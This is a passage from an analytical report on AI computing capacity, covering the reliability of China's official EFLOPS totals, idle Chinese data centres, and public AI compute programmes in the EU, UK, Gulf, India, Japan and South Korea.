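The quarterly changes are less convincing. Xinhua's growth rate implies a total of about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025, so the official figure rose by the equivalent of more than 500,000 H100s in the last three months of that year. Smugglers probably brought in fewer than that in all of 2025, so some of the rise may come from better counting. The 2026 figures are similarly odd. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) gives an NDRC figure of 2,450 EFLOPS for the end of July. Combined with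 the other totals, this would mean China added 265 EFLOPS in July and only 142 in August and September together.

Local figures are much less reliable. Hanso lists computing power for eight hubs and clusters around the end of 2024. They add up to 278 EFLOPS, nearly the whole national total of 280, even though the list has no figures for Beijing, Shanghai or most of Guangdong. At least one of the eight figures is in 16-bit operations, and others probably are too. Hanso gives 50.6 EFLOPS for the Shaoguan cluster in Guangdong, but a city official said in August 2026 that capacity there had grown to 30 EFLOPS from 5 the year before.

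China has a larger share of the world's total computing power than of its AI computing power. According to The Star's *Tech war* (2024), a Chinese government research institute put the country's share of all computing power at 26%. A provincial technology department expected China to overtake the United States by 2025. These totals include ordinary servers, of which China has many. At the end of 2025, China's AI computing power was equivalent to 1.6 million H100 chips, about 8% of the world total.

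The official total also helps test whether company accounts overlook a large stock of state-owned chips. It should include state-owned data centres, but it is slightly lower than the estimate from chip counts. State ownership may explain some of the spending missing from company accounts, but there is little sign that the chip counts omit a large number of chips.

China's 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS is modest by recent standards. Reaching it would take growth of about 37% a year from September 2026, a quarter of the latest annual rate. China would have to add about 1.7 million H100e a year, roughly what it was on course to gain from all sources in 2026. It would not need to increase the amount of computing power it adds each year, but it would have to replace any smuggled or imported chips it could no longer get.

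### Idle data centres

China announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and at least 150 were complete by the end of 2024. According to Sixth Tone, the rush began in the months after GPT-4's release, when companies stockpiled chips and local governments offered support. Hanso cites reports that struggling property investors put money into data centres and that some officials took advantage of the subsidies.

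Many of the new centres then had few customers. MIT Technology Review found local reports that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. An industry association in Beijing found that only 34–41% of racks were in use in three western clusters, below a national target of 60%. BTW Media's *China reins in data centre boom with national cloud platform* puts utilisation at 20–30% in many of the country's data centres.

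These percentages measure different things. An empty rack is unused building space and contains no chips that could sit idle. The Star also reports a use rate of less than 5%, but that was for ordinary processors in companies' private servers, so it is weak evidence about AI chips in state-backed centres. The 80% figure comes closest to measuring idle AI computing, but it is an upper estimate from the local press and dates from before the rise in demand for agents.

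Data centres can sit idle during a severe chip shortage because computing power isn't interchangeable. A developer training a large model needs thousands of similar chips with fast links between them. Many local centres were too small or too far from their customers, or had the wrong hardware. Some centres in western China had only ordinary processors when customers needed GPUs, and software differences prevented other tasks from running. Several stored data instead, so analysts called the project "East Data, West Storage".

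In 2025 the NDRC began a national review of data centres and tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March. It barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects, according to Malay Mail (2025). New projects would also need evidence that they had a customer and would meet a minimum level of use. Zhongwei, one of the western clusters, changed its incentives to reward builders only after they have found clients and installed the equipment.

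The government's main approach to existing centres is to connect them. An official plan calls for common technical standards by 2026 and a basic national connection of public computing by 2028, so that users could find and rent spare capacity anywhere in the country. By September 2026 the industry ministry had begun to monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). But better links won't make old or unsuitable chips much more useful, and long-distance lines will still cost money.

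New projects are also larger. The National Data Administration's annual report counts 42 clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips each in China at the end of 2025. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports 52 by June 2026. The industry ministry's plan calls for some clusters with 100,000 or more chips. Building larger clusters should avoid the problem of scattered small centres, although a large cluster in the wrong place would waste more money.

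### The case for more state finance

Some Chinese commentators think the country's real problem is too little investment. An article in Caixin Global argues that companies like Alibaba and Tencent grew rich from internet platforms that could add users at almost no cost, whereas an AI company has to pay for computing each time someone uses its model, and its hardware soon becomes outdated.

The article then makes a standard economic argument for subsidy. Much of the benefit of AI goes to the businesses and people who use it, and developers can't charge for all of it, so private investors put in less than would be best for society. In the United States, enthusiastic stock market investors make up for this by funding companies with enormous losses. China's investors are more cautious, its property market is weak, and low wages give employers less reason to automate. The article concludes that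 the state should step in with industrial policy and bank credit, supported by looser monetary policy.

According to Caixin's article, the state would waste some of the money and duplicate some projects, but this is a smaller danger than falling permanently behind. The United States faces the opposite risk, because its companies may be building far more than they can ever pay for. Most of the idle Chinese centres were built in an earlier, less careful rush, so they are evidence against how local governments spent the money, not necessarily against state finance.

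A bigger difficulty is that China is short of chips as well as money. The article lists US export controls among the causes of low investment, and cheaper credit would do little about those. If the draft network plan went ahead, the state would spend about $59 billion a year. If 65% of that went on equipment, as at Alphabet, and Chinese suppliers provided 80% of the equipment, about $31 billion a year would go to domestic hardware. That could buy 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs at $20,000 each, as many as Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Servers and networking would take some of the money, but the plan would still compete with Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek for most of the same chips.

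State money would probably help more if it increased the supply of chips, especially high-bandwidth memory. The chip fund and the NDRC's new chip projects are meant to do this, and guaranteed orders from a national network could encourage manufacturers to expand, but this would take years. In the next year or two, extra state spending on data centres could easily raise chip prices or produce more half-empty buildings without adding much computing power.

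## Public AI programmes in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia

According to the customs data, the United States has 72% of AI computing power and China about 10%, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. Governments in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia are trying to increase their share, mainly by buying public computers for researchers, subsidising domestic companies and hosting data centres for US companies.

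| Programme | Money announced | Public share | Hardware promised | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | about €30bn | about a third | at least 600,000 chips | mid-2028 |
| UK public computing | up to £2bn | all | about 106,000 H100e | 2030 |
| France's 2025 pledges | €109bn | very little | includes a one-gigawatt campus | various |
| UAE campus | no official total | state-linked companies | 5 GW, including 1 GW for OpenAI | first 200 MW in 2026 |
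| Saudi Arabia's Humain | no official total | state-owned company | up to 500 MW of Nvidia chips | about 2030 |
| IndiaAI Mission | 104bn rupees | all | about 38,000 chips | 2029 |
| Japan's chip and AI support | 10tn yen | all | no overall number | fiscal 2030 |
| South Korea's national centre | about 2.5tn won | under 30% | 15,000 chips | 2028 |

The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up the capacity of the AI supercomputers listed by Epoch AI. In July 2025 the United States had 69% of the listed capacity, China 18%, the EU 4% and all other countries 10%. The list covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and governments tend to publicise their machines, so the EU's true share may be smaller.

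The same data include planned capacity to 2030, which converts to about 41 million H100e in the United States, 33 million in countries outside the US, EU and China, and 2.6 million in the EU. Two-thirds of the 33 million is scheduled for 2030, and much of it may never be built.

### Computers for researchers

Europe's public research computers belong mostly to EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries. It has 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 "AI factories", which give small companies and researchers computing time and technical help. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each with roughly the computing power of an H100. It is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). France's Alice Recoque will follow in 2027, although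 an earlier EuroHPC press release listed it as already deployed.

In the United Kingdom, researchers and start-ups can use the AI Research Resource for free. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it had 5,448 Nvidia chips in the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that Cambridge has since added Zenith, a £36 million system with about six times the performance of its predecessor. Even if each Intel chip equals an H100, the three machines together have at most about 12,600 H100e.

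The government plans to expand the resource twentyfold, to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030, according to a UK government press release. That unit is easy to misread. A twentieth of the target is 21 exaflops, and dividing that by Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips gives nearly 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each. This is about twice an H100's real 8-bit speed, so the official figure must use the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises. The target is therefore

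420 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (2 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 106,000 H100e.

Treating the 420 exaflops as ordinary 16-bit operations, the unit in China's official totals, would make it look four times as large.

The UK has committed more than £2 billion to public computing, including over £1 billion for the AI Research Resource and up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to the UK government (2026). The Edinburgh machine is mainly for climate models and other simulations that need very precise arithmetic, so it adds little to AI capacity. Spending £1 billion on the target of about 100,000 H100e would allow around $14,000 for each, which is less than a GB300 chip costs per H100e, even without its server. The UK can reach the target only if chips keep getting cheaper, as they have so far.

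In June 2026 the UK government also announced a £750 million AI supercomputer for 2030 that will combine several kinds of chip. The government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £400 million of this for specialised chips, but doesn't specify how much of the £750 million was already part of the earlier £2 billion, so adding the two could count some money twice.

Japan's main public AI computer, ABCI 3.0, opened in January 2025 with 6,128 H200s. Together, JUPITER, Isambard-AI and ABCI 3.0 have about 36,000 H100e, less than half the total at Huawei's Horinger campus.

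### Subsidies for domestic companies

The EU's seven planned gigafactories are far larger than its research computers. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) describes a €30 billion project, with about €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. Companies will build and own the sites. According to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026), the public money will buy computing time on them, which gives the owners a guaranteed customer.

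The EU will commit to buying computing time at each AI gigafactory worth at most 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match that, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Only €1 billion of the EU money is firm. Another €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget, which member states haven't agreed.

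The EU's tender for AI gigafactories is for four sites with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The minimum total is 600,000 chips, or about 1.5 million H100e if they are similar to Nvidia's GB300. The press usually reports the higher minimum, 100,000 chips, for every site.

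McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that each gigafactory would be roughly four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU. That is consistent with the number of chips, since a gigafactory's 100,000 is about four times JUPITER's 24,000. But the difference in computing power would be about tenfold, because newer chips are faster.

The budget looks too small for that many top-end chips. If each GB300 needed as much power as it does in Colossus 2, 600,000 of them would require about 1.3 GW of IT power. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $49 billion, or €43 billion. The bidders would have to raise more than the planned €20 billion, get unusually low prices or use cheaper chips. Electricity will also cost them more, because EU prices can be two or three times those in the United States and China, according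 to a European Commission report that McNeil cites.

Bidding for the EU's AI gigafactories has been slow. In October 2026 the Commission moved the original deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It later gave bidders in one of the two funding categories until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

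The lack of bids for the EU's AI gigafactories three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. Spain's government has formed a consortium with Telefónica, Santander and others, and Nokia and Telia are among five companies preparing a Nordic-Baltic bid, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) says they should be operating by mid-2028.

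South Korea had a similar problem in 2025, when two tenders for its National AI Computing Center attracted no bidders. Companies disliked the government's plan to hold 51% of the venture, so the government cut its share to below 30%, and a group led by Samsung's IT services company then applied. South Korea also spent about 1.46 trillion won ($1 billion) that year on roughly 10,000 B200s and 3,000 H200s (about 26,000 H100e), which cloud companies run for domestic developers and researchers.

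In October 2025, Nvidia announced a much larger figure for South Korea, 260,000 of its GPUs, but only about 50,000 of those were for government programmes. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver planned to buy the rest for their own factories and services.

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years, a little under half of it for computing. Private cloud companies own the chips, and the government pays part of the rental cost for start-ups and researchers. By late 2025 about 38,000 chips were available through the scheme. Some developers receive large allocations, such as the 4,096 H100s that the start-up Sarvam AI got to train an Indian language model.

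Japan promised 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of public support for chips and AI up to fiscal 2030. Much of it goes to chip factories, especially those of Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, so the total is a poor measure of computing capacity. Direct subsidies for AI computing have been much smaller. In 2024, for example, the economy ministry offered five companies a total of about 72.5 billion yen ($470 million), most of it to the cloud company Sakura Internet.

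### Sites hosted for US companies

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate. If Stargate UAE gets as much computing from a gigawatt of IT power as Colossus 2 does, it will have about 1.2 million H100e, more than ten times the UK's 2030 target for its public AI computers.

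Very little of this would be available to the UAE. It provides land, electricity and capital, but OpenAI decides which models run on the chips it uses, and customers elsewhere can use the output. The UAE earns rent and gains experience in building large data centres. It can also bargain when contracts end, though the chips will be several years old by then.

The US government also has to approve chip exports to the Gulf. Under terms Reuters reported in May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to US companies building there. The first large approval for G42 was much smaller. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, or about 88,000 H100e. These limits are a better guide to how much compute the two companies may control than the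 gigawatts they have announced, although some of the chips may also serve foreign customers.

Humain, which belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, combines hosting with a national programme. It trains its own Arabic models and announced plans to install up to 500 MW of Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Later in 2025 it agreed to build a 500 MW data centre for xAI. Unlike the capacity built for xAI, the computing for Humain's own models and Saudi customers counts towards national capacity.

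War has made all these plans less certain. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Some of that Gulf money was going to Europe. In February 2025 France announced €109 billion of mostly private investment, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the UAE for a one-gigawatt campus. The French developer Mistral runs a data centre near Paris that is one of the EU's largest for AI. The computing power available to Mistral and other French users will therefore depend partly on how much they can rent from foreign-funded data centres.

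The EU's gigafactories may also serve US companies. According to Open Future, the tender lets hyperscalers be major customers and exempts some of the services they run there from the sites' sovereignty rules. Their business would help owners pay for chips that European customers don't yet need. But the EU would then support sites that rely on the companies it wants to depend on less.

### Yearly spending and computing power

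For comparison, Amazon's capital expenditure was $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The table spreads each programme evenly over five years, which is probably too short for the gigafactories because much of their public money comes from the next EU budget.

| Programme | Total, $ billion | Per year, $ billion | One year as a share of Amazon's quarter | H100e promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
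| EU gigafactories, public and private | 34 | 6.8 | 9% | 1.5 million |
| UK public computing | 2.75 | 0.55 | 0.7% | 106,000 |
| IndiaAI Mission | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.3% | about 38,000 |

The UK programme's yearly budget would cover about 15 hours of Amazon's spending. The whole gigafactory programme costs $34 billion, slightly less than Meta spent in the same quarter. The three programmes together are meant to provide about 1.6 million H100e over several years, while Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The Indian figure is based on the assumption that the average chip in the scheme equals an H100.

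The European Commission is now discussing much larger sums. Anadolu's *AB yapay zekada teknolojik bağımsızlığın yolunu arıyor* reports that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said after a summit in Dublin in November 2026 that Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment. Private investors and the next EU budget would provide the money, which would pay for computing power and European frontier models, among other things, according to trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026).

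The €500 billion, or $570 billion, is an estimate of need, and no one has committed the money. Spread over seven years, the usual length of an EU budget, it would be about $81 billion a year, roughly what Amazon spends in a quarter. The full amount is less than the large US companies expected to spend in 2026.

### The case for small programmes

A public computer can be very useful to researchers even if it is much smaller than a hyperscaler's. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours. Each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips has the same peak 8-bit speed as the ones DeepSeek used, so together they could in principle repeat that run in about three weeks. Most academic experiments are far smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute has used Isambard-AI to study data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data. Companies have less reason to pay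 for that kind of work, and universities can rarely afford to rent thousands of chips.

The security argument is that a foreign government or company can cut off access to AI. Hazell, who works for the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, says that in June 2026 a US export order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, and that Anthropic switched them off for every customer. A country with its own chips could keep essential services running on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

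Those models may be less capable than the ones the country lost, and someone has to prepare them in advance. Nearly all the chips are also American. The EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help gigafactory bidders get hardware, so its programme depends on US export policy. If the United States stopped sales, chips already in Europe would keep working, but their owners could struggle to replace them.

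Britain has the more modest aim of gaining bargaining power. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) accepts that Britain won't reproduce the whole supply chain and looks for parts of it where British companies could become hard to replace. The government has promised to spend £150 million on new kinds of inference chip if they meet its specifications. That is a small sum for Nvidia, but an order of that size could decide whether a company like Fractile or Olix survives. These two British chip start-ups have raised about £320 million between them. Britain will gain leverage only if one of the resulting chips is good enough to attract large foreign customers.

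### The case that they are too small for frontier training

At 20% utilisation, Isambard-AI would need nearly 14 years to perform the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations used to train a leading model, GPT-6 Astra. A large EU gigafactory with 100,000 GB300s could do it in about 110 days if no one else used the site.

But the gigafactories won't open until about 2028. If the largest training runs keep growing threefold a year, a frontier run will be about seven times as large by then and would occupy the same site for more than two years. Faster chips might reduce that to about 17 months, but Epoch AI thinks a run stops being worthwhile after nine. Using all seven sites together would help, but they will be in different countries and have many other customers. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

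Money spread over many programmes also buys less frontier capacity than the same money in one place. The EU has reason to spread its money, because 18 member states are contributing and want access for their own companies and researchers. A single European developer with most of the 1.5 million H100e would have nearly as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That was enough to compete with the leading developers then, but by 2028 it would probably be a small fraction of what they use.

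Governments can get a lot from machines with thousands or tens of thousands of chips, both for research and for protecting essential services. The gigafactories are harder to justify on those grounds, because they are much larger than most researchers need and still too small to keep up with frontier developers. Their value will depend mainly on whether European companies want enough computing, for smaller models or for inference, to fill them. If they don't, hyperscalers are the most likely to rent the spare capacity.
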